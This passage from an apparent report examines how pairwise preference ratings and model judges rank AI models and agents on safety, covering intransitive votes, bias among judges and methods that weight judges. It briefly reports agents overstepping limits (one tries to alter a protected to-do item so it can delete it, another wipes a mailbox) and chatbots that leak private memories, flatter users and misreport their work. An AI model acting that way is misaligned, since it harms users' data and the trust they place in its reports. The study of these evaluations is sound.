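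Even when votes follow harmlessness this closely, the rating can rank models differently from their failure rates. Suppose model X scores +2 on 82 questions out of 100 and −2 on the other 18, while model Y scores +1 on all of them. If every vote goes to the less harmful answer, X wins 82 to 18 and leads by 263 Elo points, even though it fails on 18 per cent of questions and Y fails on none. A dangerous answer from X counts as one loss, the same as a slightly weaker answer from Y, just as the agent that wiped one mailbox in a hundred lost only one comparison.

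### Do surface features outweigh safety?

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the votes from different groups of features. They fitted a separate logistic regression for each group and measured how much each one improved on guessing, using a pseudo-R² where 0 means no improvement.

| Features used | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Harmlessness and accuracy scores | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
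| Refusing, or referring the patient onwards | 0.0002 |
| All of them together | 0.731 |

The researchers convert the first three figures into shares of 48.3, 51.6 and 0.1 per cent and conclude that surface features slightly outweigh safety. However, these shares don't show the large overlap between the two groups of features. The first two values add up to 1.139, but all the features together reach only 0.731, so much of what predicts a vote is common to both groups. Adding the surface features to the safety scores raises the value by 0.18, and adding the safety scores to the surface features raises it by 0.14. It is also questionable to call completeness a "surface" feature in medicine, because an answer that leaves out a warning sign may be unsafe.

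Models refused in fewer than 2 per cent of responses to both short and long cases. A behavior this rare explains little of the overall variation even if it loses nearly every vote, so the small figure for refusals does not show that clinicians tolerate caution either. Agents that handle risky requests may refuse much more often.

Winning answers were longer than losing ones, and the link between preference and quality was weaker among long answers. The models' preference scores had rank correlations of 0.62 with accuracy and 0.25 with harmlessness for short answers, compared with 0.01 and −0.14 for long answers. Long answers may be more common in harder cases, so length itself may not be the cause.

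### Correcting the votes with safety scores

As a remedy, Elhassan and colleagues reversed every vote in which the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refitted the ratings. Several of the more cautious models rose, and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones fell.

The correction is easy to apply but changes few votes. Judging by the contradiction rates, it would reverse between 4 and about 6 per cent of the 5,168 fully scored comparisons. It would not change the 42 per cent in which the two answers tied on harmlessness, unless accuracy triggered a reversal. A reversed vote still counts as one vote, so model X would keep its 263-point lead over model Y. An evaluator who has collected safety scores can also publish the failure rates, as the researchers recommend.

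### A case where ratings and failures agree

In *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, the models people preferred tended to fail less often. One kind of failure is leaking a private memory into a conversation where it does not belong, such as mentioning a health problem in a conversation about work. Another is sycophancy, when a chatbot uses its memories to tell users what they want to hear. Six people gave 150 ratings comparing eight models, and the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to those ratings. The resulting Elo ratings correlated at −0.896 with the rate of leaks and −0.884 with the rate of sycophancy.

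Failure rates varied far more among the models in *PersistBench* than among the medical models. GPT-5.2 leaked memories in 1.5 per cent of cases on a single attempt, while a reasoning version of Qwen3 did so in 76 per cent. The medical models' harmlessness failure rates all lay between 5 and 18 per cent. Models are much easier to rank correctly when some of them fail most of the time. *PersistBench* warns that 150 ratings are too few to estimate the size of the gaps between models.

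### Ratings checked against known answers

EigenBench's ratings matched an answer key fairly well on science questions. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) reports a broader check of this kind, covering five benchmarks with 10 to 27 models on each. The study concerns the correctness of answers to questions, not the safety of agents.

Remeli and Hardt turned multiple-choice questions into open ones by removing the options. A judge model read two answers to the same question, without the answer key, and picked the one it was more confident was correct. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these choices and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by accuracy. As a baseline, they also had each judge mark single answers as right or wrong.

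The table shows how closely the rankings from two of the five judges agree with the accuracy ranking. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means half the pairs of models are in the wrong order, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Benchmark | GPT-OSS 20B, comparing | GPT-OSS 20B, marking | Phi-4, comparing | Phi-4, marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 | −0.09 |
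| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.16 | −0.48 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.44 |

With GPT-OSS 20B as judge, comparing answers put only 6 to 9 per cent of pairs in the wrong order on four of the benchmarks. The exception was SimpleQA, where the judge could answer 4.9 per cent of the questions itself. Even there, it ranked models better by comparing answers than by marking them. Comparing did not always help a weak judge. Gemma 3 27B, another of the five judges, scored 0.24 on SimpleQA by comparing and 0.67 by marking.

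In about 58 per cent of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, yet these votes still carried information. Using them alone, GPT-OSS 20B reached an average agreement of 0.68, compared with 0.80 using all votes. One reason is that weaker models often fail to stop after their answer and repeat themselves, which judges dislike. When the researchers added repetition to the first answer, its chance of winning fell from 65 to 29 per cent if both answers were right or both were wrong. When only one answer was right, the repetition made no clear difference.

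The judges were thus relying partly on a cue that happened to accompany accuracy. The apology in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiment is a similar cue. It usually accompanies a refusal, so it helps a judge spot safe answers, but not when a model apologizes and then complies. Remeli and Hardt did not test models trained to win comparisons, which are the most likely to show the cue without the accuracy.

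Their results also leave out refusals to answer, which matter a great deal for safety. On SimpleQA, the Claude models declined to answer between 36 and 62 per cent of the questions, and the researchers removed every comparison that included such a response. When Phi-4 graded answers one at a time, it marked about 77 per cent of these non-answers as incorrect, which lowered the more cautious models in its ranking. A judge may well also penalize an agent that stops to ask.

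### An agent that failed less and lost more

In one experiment on agents, a pairwise safety score and a failure rate diverged. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that cause harm by pursuing a goal too single-mindedly. They ran the agents on tasks from ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the result of each tool call.

The researchers compared an unmodified agent with three safety methods. Under Self-Defense, the agent's own model checks each proposed action and looks for another if it finds the action unsafe. Goal Priority adds an instruction to put safety first. LCO, the researchers' own method, lists safety rules before the task begins, then generates several possible actions and selects among them.

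| Agent | Failure rate | Pairwise safety score | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, unmodified | 33.10% | – | 6.22 |
| with Self-Defense | 9.79% | 0.38 | 4.37 |
| with Goal Priority | 14.58% | 0.59 | 7.70 |
| with LCO | 6.29% | 0.70 | 6.36 |
| GPT-4, unmodified | 22.22% | – | 7.57 |
| with Self-Defense | 6.99% | 0.33 | 4.17 |
| with Goal Priority | 16.23% | 0.67 | 7.58 |
| with LCO | 6.99% | 0.70 | 7.28 |

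Self-Defense cut the Llama agent's failure rate by more than two thirds, but its pairwise score against the unmodified agent was 0.38. GPT-4 judged the runs for both measures. For the failure rate, it marked a run as a failure if the agent had pursued its goal in an unsafe way, even if the system had blocked the attempt. For the pairwise score, it compared a run by each agent and picked the safer and more robust one, or answered "None" if it found no significant difference.

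Wan and colleagues do not say how a "None" enters the score, and the rule matters. Suppose a judge looked only at the recorded failures, and both Llama agents failed on x per cent of tasks. The Self-Defense agent would win on 33.10 − x per cent, lose on 9.79 − x per cent and tie on the rest. Its score would then be:

- between 0.77 and 1, if ties are left out
- 0.62, if each tie counts as half a win, as it does for Agarwal and colleagues
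- between 0.23 and 0.33, if a tie counts as no win

Under the last rule, 0.38 would be better than expected from the failures and would not mean that the judge usually preferred the unmodified agent.

The GPT-4 rows show that the tie rule cannot be the whole explanation. Self-Defense and LCO have the same failure rate there, but their scores are 0.33 and 0.70. A judge who looked only at failures would have given both methods at least 0.76 if ties were left out, 0.58 if they counted as half-wins, and at most 0.22 if they counted as no wins, so no single rule fits both scores. LCO's failure rate is uncertain, since the paper gives it as 6.99 per cent in the main results and 0.69 per cent in a later experiment, but the lower figure doesn't remove the conflict.

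The judge's instructions suggest that it also rewarded agents for continuing the task. The instructions put safety first but also include robustness, and they allow an agent to skip an unsafe step as long as it completes the others correctly. An agent that gives up early could therefore lose to one that carries on. This fits the helpfulness scores, which are lowest for Self-Defense on all four models that Wan and colleagues tested. Across the 12 combinations of model and method, the pairwise score correlates at 0.66 with helpfulness and only 0.21 with the drop in failure rate. The explanation doesn't fit every result, because Self-Defense on GPT-3.5 had a pairwise score of 0.71 despite a helpfulness score of only 4.57.

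The pairwise judgments may also reflect real dangers that the failure rate does not capture. A run counts as one failure whether the agent tried to edit a protected entry or leaked a customer database, while a judge comparing two runs can take severity into account. Both measures come from GPT-4 and neither is ground truth, so the results cannot show which is more accurate.

The agents also did not always face the same situation. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to delete all to-do items with "Test" in the title. The unmodified agent found three items, one of them protected, and tried to change the protected item's status so that it could delete it. The LCO agent never encountered the protected item. It found two different items, both linked to other work, so it stopped and told the user. An evaluator who wants to compare the agents' caution would have to start both with the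 same to-do list.

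## What happens when preferences run in a circle?

Even if every vote goes to the safer run, the votes may not fit any ranking of the agents. Judges can prefer agent P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. This is called intransitivity, and it can happen even when the judges are careful and unbiased.

### Three agents and three hazards

Suppose agents P, Q and R clean up the same mailboxes. A judge checks for three hazards: leaking private messages, deleting things the owner wanted to keep, and giving the owner a false account of the work.

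| | Privacy | Destructive actions | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | P | R | Q |
| Middle | Q | P | R |
| Least safe | R | Q | P |

A judge who considers the hazards equally serious might reasonably prefer whichever agent is safer on more of them. P is safer than Q on privacy and destructive actions, Q is safer than R on privacy and honesty, and R is safer than P on destructive actions and honesty. The judge therefore prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P, despite applying the same rule each time.

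A group's preferences can also run in a circle, even if every member has a consistent ranking. Suppose ten judges care only about privacy, ten only about destructive actions and ten only about honesty. P then beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each by 20 votes to 10. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in 1785.

The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent these votes. Each agent wins 30 of its 60 comparisons, so all three get the same rating of 1,000. The model therefore predicts a 50-50 split for every pair, but the judges split 67 to 33 on each one. Anyone who saw only the ratings would think the agents were interchangeable, even though R is the worst at keeping mail private, Q is the worst at preserving it, and P is the worst at telling the truth about it.

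### Telling noise and bias from a real conflict

Random noise also produces circles. If judges cast one vote on each pair among three evenly matched agents, two of the eight possible outcomes are circular, so a circle appears a quarter of the time. In the earlier worked example, agent A is clearly ahead of B and C, but the fitted model still implies a circle in about 21 per cent of such sets of three votes.

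These circles fade as votes accumulate, so an evaluator can detect them by repeating the comparisons with new tasks or judges. A simple check is to add up the leads around the loop, which should come to zero. The sum is about 44 Elo points for A, B and C, and about 361 for P, Q and R. With 30 independent votes per pair, chance typically moves the sum by about 116 points in either direction, so it could easily produce 44 points but would rarely produce 361.

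Repeating comparisons in the same order does not remove position bias. A judge that always favors the run it reads first will produce a circle every time it reads P before Q, Q before R and R before P. Swapping the order reverses all three verdicts, which reveals the bias.

A circle caused by a real conflict between criteria remains after both tests. The evaluator can confirm the conflict by asking for a separate vote on each hazard. For P, Q and R, these votes produce three consistent rankings instead of a circle, and the rankings give a user much more information than three ratings of 1,000.

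### Measuring how circular the votes are

With more agents, an evaluator needs a summary. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use one that Kendall and Babington Smith devised in 1940. It counts circular triads, meaning trios of competitors whose results form a circle. If every pair of n agents has one winner, and agent i beats s_i others, then

circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

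The first term counts all trios. A trio has no circle exactly when one member beats the other two, and the second term counts those trios.

Suppose five agents have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. There are ten trios, and the formula gives 10 − 8 = 2 circular ones, compared with an average of 2.5 if coin flips decided every vote. Neither circle includes the agent with four wins, because it lost to nobody. The votes are enough to identify the best agent, but they give little evidence about the order of the other four.

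Pokharel and colleagues convert the count to a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the number of circular triads divided by the largest number possible. The coefficient is 1 if there are no circles and close to 0 if the judge votes at random on a large group of competitors. Five agents can have at most five circular triads, so the example scores 0.6.

Counting triads ignores margins, so a 16–14 result counts the same as 30–0. The Hodge decomposition uses the margins to find the ratings whose gaps best fit the observed gaps by least squares, and treats the remainder as cyclic. For A, B and C, the observed gaps of 120, 70 and 147 points split into fitted gaps of 106, 56 and 162, plus a cyclic part of about 15 points on each pair. The fitted gaps are almost identical to those from Bradley-Terry.

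The cyclic part accounts for 1.5 per cent of the sum of the squared gaps for A, B and C, and 100 per cent for P, Q and R. If some pairs never met, the decomposition has a further part for inconsistencies around longer loops.

Noise inflates the cyclic share, especially when there are many agents. If n agents are equally good and every pair has the same number of votes, the expected cyclic share is about 1 − 2/n, or 33 per cent for three agents and 80 per cent for ten. An evaluator should therefore simulate votes from the fitted Bradley-Terry model and check whether the real votes are more cyclic than the simulated ones.

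### How often language models judge in circles

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for circles in judgements of answer quality. It used 20 chatbots' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. The judge, either GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared two answers at a time, twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its probability of preferring each one.

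An average between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent counted as a tie. A trio of verdicts was inconsistent if it formed a circle or if its ties clashed with its wins. Ties and wins clashed if, for example, one answer tied with a second, the second tied with a third, and the first beat the third. The researchers also repeated the count without the tie band, so that essentially only circles counted as inconsistent. The table shows the share of instructions with inconsistent verdicts for four trios of chatbots.

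| Chatbots compared | GPT-4 Turbo, with ties | GPT-4 Turbo, circles only | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, circles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart in quality | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| One ahead of two close ones | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Two close ones ahead of a third | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close in quality | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

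Full circles occurred less than 3 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from coin flips. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, they were most common when the chatbots were close in quality, which is also when a user most needs help choosing.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's low rate of full circles does not show that it judged well. For more than 96 per cent of instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on at least one of the three pairs. A judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a circle, and Xu and colleagues suspect that fixed biases like this one kept GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts consistent once they had averaged out the effect of order.

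Order also accounts for most of GPT-4 Turbo's inconsistencies. In the trio of close chatbots, it gave inconsistent verdicts on 68 instructions, and swapping the order changed at least one verdict on 67 of them. Xu and colleagues argue that the judge's shifting criteria are a second cause, but the one remaining case is weak evidence for that. Averaging both orders, instead of using one random order, reduced GPT-4 Turbo's inconsistencies by 17 to 44 per cent. Averaging slightly increased GPT-3.5 Turbo's inconsistencies, because many of its averages fell into the tie band.

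Some common ways of prompting a judge made its preferences less consistent. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to reason before its verdict made it less sensitive to answer order but raised the number of instructions it judged inconsistently from 68 to 153. Letting it declare ties as well raised the number of full circles from 47 to 92. A checklist of questions about the answer, without the reasoning, helped slightly. Evaluators of agents often want both reasoning and ties, so they should measure the effect on their own judge.

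How an evaluator combines results from the two orders can matter more than the choice of judge. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested two methods on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. One takes the judge's most likely verdict in each order and combines the two verdicts, while the other averages the judge's probabilities across both orders before picking a winner. The paper's count of clashes, like Xu and colleagues' main one, includes those involving ties.

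| Judge | Verdicts combined | Probabilities averaged first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2–2.6% | 0.3–0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8–23.4% | 2.3–4.0% |

The higher figure in each range comes from asking the judge to reason first. Wang and colleagues also had the judges score each answer separately. Comparing average scores cannot produce a circle, because each answer has a single number. But these scores hide conflicts as well as errors. For example, a judge who averaged the three hazards would give P, Q and R the same score.

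Pokharel and colleagues studied judgements closer to safety. Three small language models decided which of two households seeking homeless services was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients should be seen first. The coefficient of consistency ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, so roughly 2 to 5 per cent of trios were circular.

Each judge was also run twice, on separate samples of pairs, to compare the two rankings. On the data about families, Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest consistency, 0.79, but the highest agreement between its two rankings, 0.93 on a scale where 1 means the same order. A ranking can therefore be stable even when many of the preferences behind it run in circles.

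Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of circular trios stayed flat as the number of cases grew, whereas a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced strengths predicts a steep fall. This is weak evidence against the model, because they varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets of the same data, and a random subset has the same expected share of circular trios as the whole.

None of these rates concerns the safety of AI agents. Circular preferences could well be more common there, because one trajectory can go wrong in several unrelated ways and judges may weigh them differently.

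### Fixed baselines and round-robins

To save money, some evaluators compare every agent with a single baseline instead of with one another. When preferences run in a circle, the choice of baseline determines which agent comes first. If P is the baseline, R wins 67 per cent of its comparisons and Q wins 33 per cent, so the ranking is R, P, Q. If Q is the baseline, the ranking is P, Q, R, and if R is the baseline, it is Q, R, P.

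Xu and colleagues ranked their 20 chatbots 20 times, using each one as the baseline in turn. Only 20 per cent of the chatbots held the same position in all the rankings. On average, 61 per cent kept their place between any two rankings. Some of this movement may be noise among closely matched chatbots. The chatbots' overall win rates contained no full circle, only milder inconsistencies. For example, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied with each other, but GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72 per cent of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68 per cent of the time.

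To deal with circular preferences, Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin, in which every chatbot is compared with every other and a Bradley-Terry fit combines the results. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.950 to 0.964. Without the correction, the correlations were 0.814 and 0.854, so the judge's bias toward long answers evidently distorted the rankings more than the circular preferences did.

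A full round-robin requires many matches, so the paper also introduces a tournament that pairs each newcomer with the opponents closest to its current rating. On a leaderboard of 20, a newcomer needs about 5 opponents instead of 19, and the rankings were almost as good as those from a full round-robin.

A round-robin removes the dependence on a baseline, but it does not resolve a real conflict in the preferences. P, Q and R all received 1,000 even after a round-robin.

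In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) discarded the most circular votes before fitting the ratings. They reworded each MT-Bench question four times, had a judge compare 20 models on every version, and kept the versions with the fewest circles. With GPT-5 as judge, the average distance from the Chatbot Arena ranking fell from 0.068 to 0.056, on a scale where 0 means the same order and 1 means the reverse. The rankings improved in five of the eight subject categories.

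This filter would be risky for safety because the tasks with the most circles may be the ones where privacy, destructiveness and honesty conflict, and removing them would hide that conflict. Huang and colleagues themselves warn that a strongly biased judge can have preferences without circles and still be wrong.

### When the head-to-head winner does not come first

Even without a circle, a Bradley-Terry or Elo rating can rank an agent below one that it beats. Suppose judges make 100 comparisons of each pair among agents D, E and F. D beats both E and F by 55 to 45, while E beats F by 90 to 10. D is the Condorcet winner because it wins both of its match-ups. But when all pairs have the same number of comparisons, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks agents by total wins, and E has 135 to D's 110. The ratings are 1,088 for E, 1,025 for D and 887 for F, whereas a fit to D and E alone would rank D first.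 The model with all three agents predicts that judges will prefer E to D 59 per cent of the time, but they did so only 45 per cent of the time.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024). For pairwise votes, it looks for the ratings θ that minimize

Σ 1 / (1 + exp((θ_winner − θ_loser) / τ))

where the sum runs over all votes, the ratings must stay within a fixed range, and τ is a small number. A vote adds almost nothing if the ratings clearly agree with it, and almost 1 if they clearly contradict it. The total is therefore close to the number of votes that the ranking gets wrong. The order D, E, F contradicts 100 votes and E, D, F contradicts 110, so D comes first.

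This holds for any Condorcet winner. The votes between D and E add 45 + 10 / (1 + exp((θ_D − θ_E) / τ)) to the total, which always falls as D's rating rises. The same is true of D's votes against F, so the best solution puts D at the top of the range. But in a Bradley-Terry fit, the penalty for a contradicted vote keeps growing with the rating gap, and the ratings have to spread out to fit E's lopsided win over F.

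The right winner depends on the decision being made. Someone choosing between D and E should follow the votes that compared them, which favor D. E's larger total mostly reflects how badly F did. But Soft Condorcet Optimization cannot pick a single winner from a real circle either. For P, Q and R, the orders P-Q-R, Q-R-P and R-P-Q each contradict 40 votes, so all three are equally good answers under this method.

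### How much circularity is too much?

A single rating per model can predict votes well without being exactly right. Huang and colleagues tested this by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to some of their votes and predicting the rest. With all question versions included, one rating per model predicted the unseen votes at least as well as a separate win rate for each of the 190 pairs. This held with both GPT-5 and a smaller model as the judge. Each win rate came from only about 40 votes, so noise may have made those predictions less accurate, and the test could miss moderate circularity. Still, the result suggests that rare circles do little harm to average predictions of answer quality.

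Huang and colleagues treat a cyclic share of 20 per cent or more as one of several warning signs about a fit. Suppose three agents have ratings 100 points apart, so the model predicts that each will beat the next 64 per cent of the time. At a cyclic share of 20 per cent, the cyclic part is about 71 points on each pair, so the actual figure could be 54 or 73 per cent. If the share passes a third, the cyclic part can exceed the 100-point gaps and the three agents can form a full circle. For evenly spaced agents, it is therefore reasonable to publish separate ratings for each hazard once the cyclic share reaches 20 per cent beyond what noise explains, and a single rating is misleading above a third.

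Even an overall cyclic share of less than 1 per cent can reverse the order of the top two agents if they are 20 points apart and a third is 300 points below them. Before choosing between the top two, a user should look at the votes that compared them directly.

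## How much does the rating depend on who judges?

Two evaluators can run agents A and B on the same mailboxes, collect equally many direct votes, and publish opposite rankings because they recruited different judges. Suppose cautious judges, who object to any deletion the owner did not approve, prefer A to B 90 per cent of the time. The other judges mostly want the job finished and prefer A only 20 per cent of the time. If cautious judges cast a share c of the votes, A wins

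0.9c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.2 + 0.7c

of the comparisons. That exceeds one half only if c is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

| Votes from cautious judges | Votes for A | A's lead over B in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | −241 |
| 30% | 41% | −63 |
| 43% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 62% | 85 |
| 100% | 90% | 382 |

The agents behave identically in every row, so the order of A and B reflects the mix of judges as well as the agents.

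The rating depends on each group's share of the votes, so judges who vote more often have more influence. If 50 of 100 judges are cautious but the other 50 vote twice as often, the cautious judges cast only a third of the votes and B leads by 47 points.

### How much real rater pools differ

*compar:IA*, the French government's public chatbot arena, publishes its Bradley-Terry ranking with a warning that the positions are only indicative, because the votes depend on who uses the site and who chooses to vote (*compar:IA*, 2026).

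*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) measured how chatbot rankings based on general preference vary with who judges. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. In Britain, Magistral Medium ranked second among people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those 55 and over.

Judgements of safety also vary between demographic groups, at least for generated images. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated small rater pools by repeatedly drawing five ratings per image from one group and five from everyone else. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged as biased 24 to 28 images that the other raters had marked safe.

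A ranking can stay the same even when groups of judges disagree on many items. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), replacing one pool of annotators with another reversed the verdict on 29.8 per cent of items, yet the order of six models did not change. The same change reordered a ranking of ten models with probability 0.86, probably because ten models leave smaller gaps between neighbors. An evaluator comparing three or four agents could therefore see a stable order and wrongly conclude that the choice of judges hardly matters.

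### Skill and values

A judge who lacks skill may vote for B's mailbox run because they read the log too quickly and missed the deleted lease. Another judge with different values may see the deletion and still vote for B because they think a tidy mailbox was worth the risk.

Unskilled judges mostly add noise. If careful judges prefer agent A to agent B 90 per cent of the time and inattentive ones do so 55 per cent of the time, an even mix of the two groups prefers A 72.5 per cent of the time. A's lead falls from 382 points to 168, but A still comes first. Giving the inattentive judges less weight brings the rating closer to the one the careful judges would produce alone.

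A difference in values between judges can reverse the order of the agents, as in the opening example, however careful the judges are. Someone has to decide whose values the rating should represent. Because a statistical model uses only the votes, a judge who often disagrees with the others looks unreliable, whatever the reason for the disagreement.

### Estimating each judge's ability

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, add one number per judge to the Bradley-Terry model. If judge k has ability θ_k, then

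P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ_k(a − b)))

A judge with an ability of zero votes at random. A judge with high ability shows a clear preference even when two systems differ only slightly in strength, and a judge with negative ability tends to prefer the lower-rated system.

The model estimates the strengths and the judges' abilities together. A judge's ability rises when their votes agree with the current ratings, and their votes then count for more. Each vote pulls on A's rating in proportion to θ_k × (S − E), which is the Elo update with the judge's ability in place of K.

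The votes alone cannot determine which end of the ranking is the top, because reversing the sign of every strength and every judge's ability leaves all the probabilities unchanged. When Liu and colleagues ran the fit from five random starting points without a rule for the direction, two runs gave one order and three gave its reverse. They fix the direction by requiring the abilities to add up to 1, which assumes that most judges vote responsibly.

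The method was tested on 4,321 Chatbot Arena votes by 42 people, each of whom had voted at least 50 times. It scored 0.7581 at predicting votes, compared with 0.7492 for ordinary Elo, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain is small given the reported uncertainty of about 0.007 on each figure.

The benefit was larger when the researchers corrupted the votes of up to half the judges by randomizing them, reversing them or turning them into ties. Turning all of these judges' votes into ties hardly affected any method. In the other cases, am-ELO cut the resulting inconsistency in the rankings to about 30 per cent of its level under ordinary Elo. It also identified the corrupted judges with about 90 per cent accuracy.

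Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use almost the same formula for language-model judges:

P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ_k(a − b)))

Each judge k has a positive value γ_k. The γ values multiply to 1, and the models' strengths add up to zero. In one experiment, the judges' γ values ranged from 0.046 to 3.511. If two models' strengths differ by 0.5, the judge with the highest γ prefers the stronger model 85 per cent of the time, and the judge with the lowest γ prefers it 51 per cent of the time.

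The researchers also simulated what happens when an evaluator ignores such differences. As votes accumulated, the intervals from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit missed the true strengths more often, because they shrank around a biased estimate. Intervals from the judge-aware fit contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time, as they should.

The best evidence from real chatbot comparisons is a test against human votes, in which ten language models judged answers from Chatbot Arena. Weighting their judgments raised the rank correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. GPT-4 moved from third place to first, but its lead over the next model was only 0.003 and its interval was 0.43 wide.

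In another test, with six weaker judges and two stronger ones, weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. The reference was itself a weighted fit to the full data, so the comparison favors the weighted method.

Xu, Tan and colleagues also report narrower intervals after weighting. On the Chatbot Arena data, the average width fell from 0.278 to 0.264, but the gap between the best and worst models shrank by about a third, so the intervals became wider relative to that gap.

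### How weighting can silence a minority

In the opening example, suppose cautious judges cast 30 per cent of the votes and disagree with the other judges about every other agent in the same way. An ordinary fit puts B 63 points ahead. am-ELO gives the cautious judges negative abilities because they keep preferring agents that the majority rates lower, so a cautious judge's vote for A reduces A's rating.

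Liu and colleagues recommend warning or excluding judges whose ability is negative or below a threshold. Excluding the cautious judges would raise B's lead from 63 to 241 points. In the corruption experiment, detecting judges with reversed votes counted as a success, but a minority of judges with opposite values would produce the same data.

The judge-aware framework does not allow γ to be negative, so it would shrink the cautious judges' γ towards zero and largely ignore their judgments. Xu, Tan and colleagues caution that γ measures how sharply a judge responds to the ranking the model has learned, not whether the judge is correct.

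If the judges disagree about values, separate ratings for each group of judges are more useful. An owner who learns that A leads by 382 points among cautious judges and trails by 241 among the rest can decide which group to follow. EigenBench preserves this kind of difference within a single statistical model by giving each judge separate weights.

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, keep a single list but build it under a different rule. Roughly, no sufficiently large group of users should prefer some model outside the top of the list to every model at the top. They found that ordinary Bradley-Terry rankings of chatbots can break this rule on real arena votes. For mailbox agents, the rule could keep an agent that cautious owners trust near the top even if most voters preferred faster agents.

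### Juries of language models

Many evaluators ask several language models to judge and combine their verdicts. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, designed a weighted fit for such juries. Each judge reports a probability that one text is better than another, and the model is

P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)/σ_k))

A small σ_k means the judge discriminates sharply, so 1/σ_k plays the same role as γ_k. Fitting probabilities instead of plain votes lets the method distinguish a judgement made with 51 per cent confidence from one made with 95 per cent confidence.

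The researchers had eight small open models compare summaries of news articles, then measured the rank correlation with human scores. Averaging the models' probabilities gave a correlation of 0.452, a Bradley-Terry fit with equal weights gave 0.494, and the weighted fit gave 0.505. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504. Weighting thus reduced the effect of the weaker judges but barely improved on the best one. It is still useful because an evaluator without human scores might not know which judge is best.

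The judges' estimated reliabilities correlated at 0.72 with their agreement with people and at 0.90 with how well they avoided circular preferences. But Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges favor long answers, that bias may survive in the ranking, because without ground truth nobody can distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

### How closely a model judge reproduces human ratings

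*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human votes in 2,000 chatbot comparisons with those of a language model, Gemma 4 31B, and refitted the Elo ratings. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 10, and a formula converts the difference between the two scores into a probability of winning. For the 20 models in the test, the new ratings differed from those based on human votes by 54 points on average.

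Some of that is sampling noise, but an error of this size matters for close comparisons. If the errors for different models are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the ratings would reverse a true 50-point lead about 30 per cent of the time, a 100-point lead about 15 per cent and a 200-point lead about 2 per cent.

An average can also hide one very large error. If 19 models were off by 41 points each and the twentieth by 300, the mean error would still be 54. In a safety ranking, the twentieth might be an unusually cautious model that people trust but the judge marks down for refusing.

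Agreement on individual votes was much weaker. On English prompts, Gemma's chance-corrected agreement with human voters was 0.17. When the researchers judged 200 comparisons themselves, they reached only about 0.2, so much of the disagreement comes from people's different tastes. All of these figures concern general preference between chatbots, so an evaluator of agent safety would have to measure the judge's error separately.

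### Agreement about agents

In the human audit for *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, two annotators labelled each of 160 agent runs as safe or unsafe, and they agreed on 128. The main judge model, GPT-5.4, matched individual annotators' labels 78 per cent of the time. On the 128 runs where both annotators agreed, it matched them 109 times. The audit did not test pairwise comparisons.

The judges in *SafePro* (Zhou, Jangam and colleagues, 2026) were more consistent in how they compared agents. The benchmark has 275 harmful professional tasks, such as writing a legal memo that plays down a client's violations. Three language models judged the runs of three agents built on those same models. The table shows the share of runs that each judge marked unsafe.

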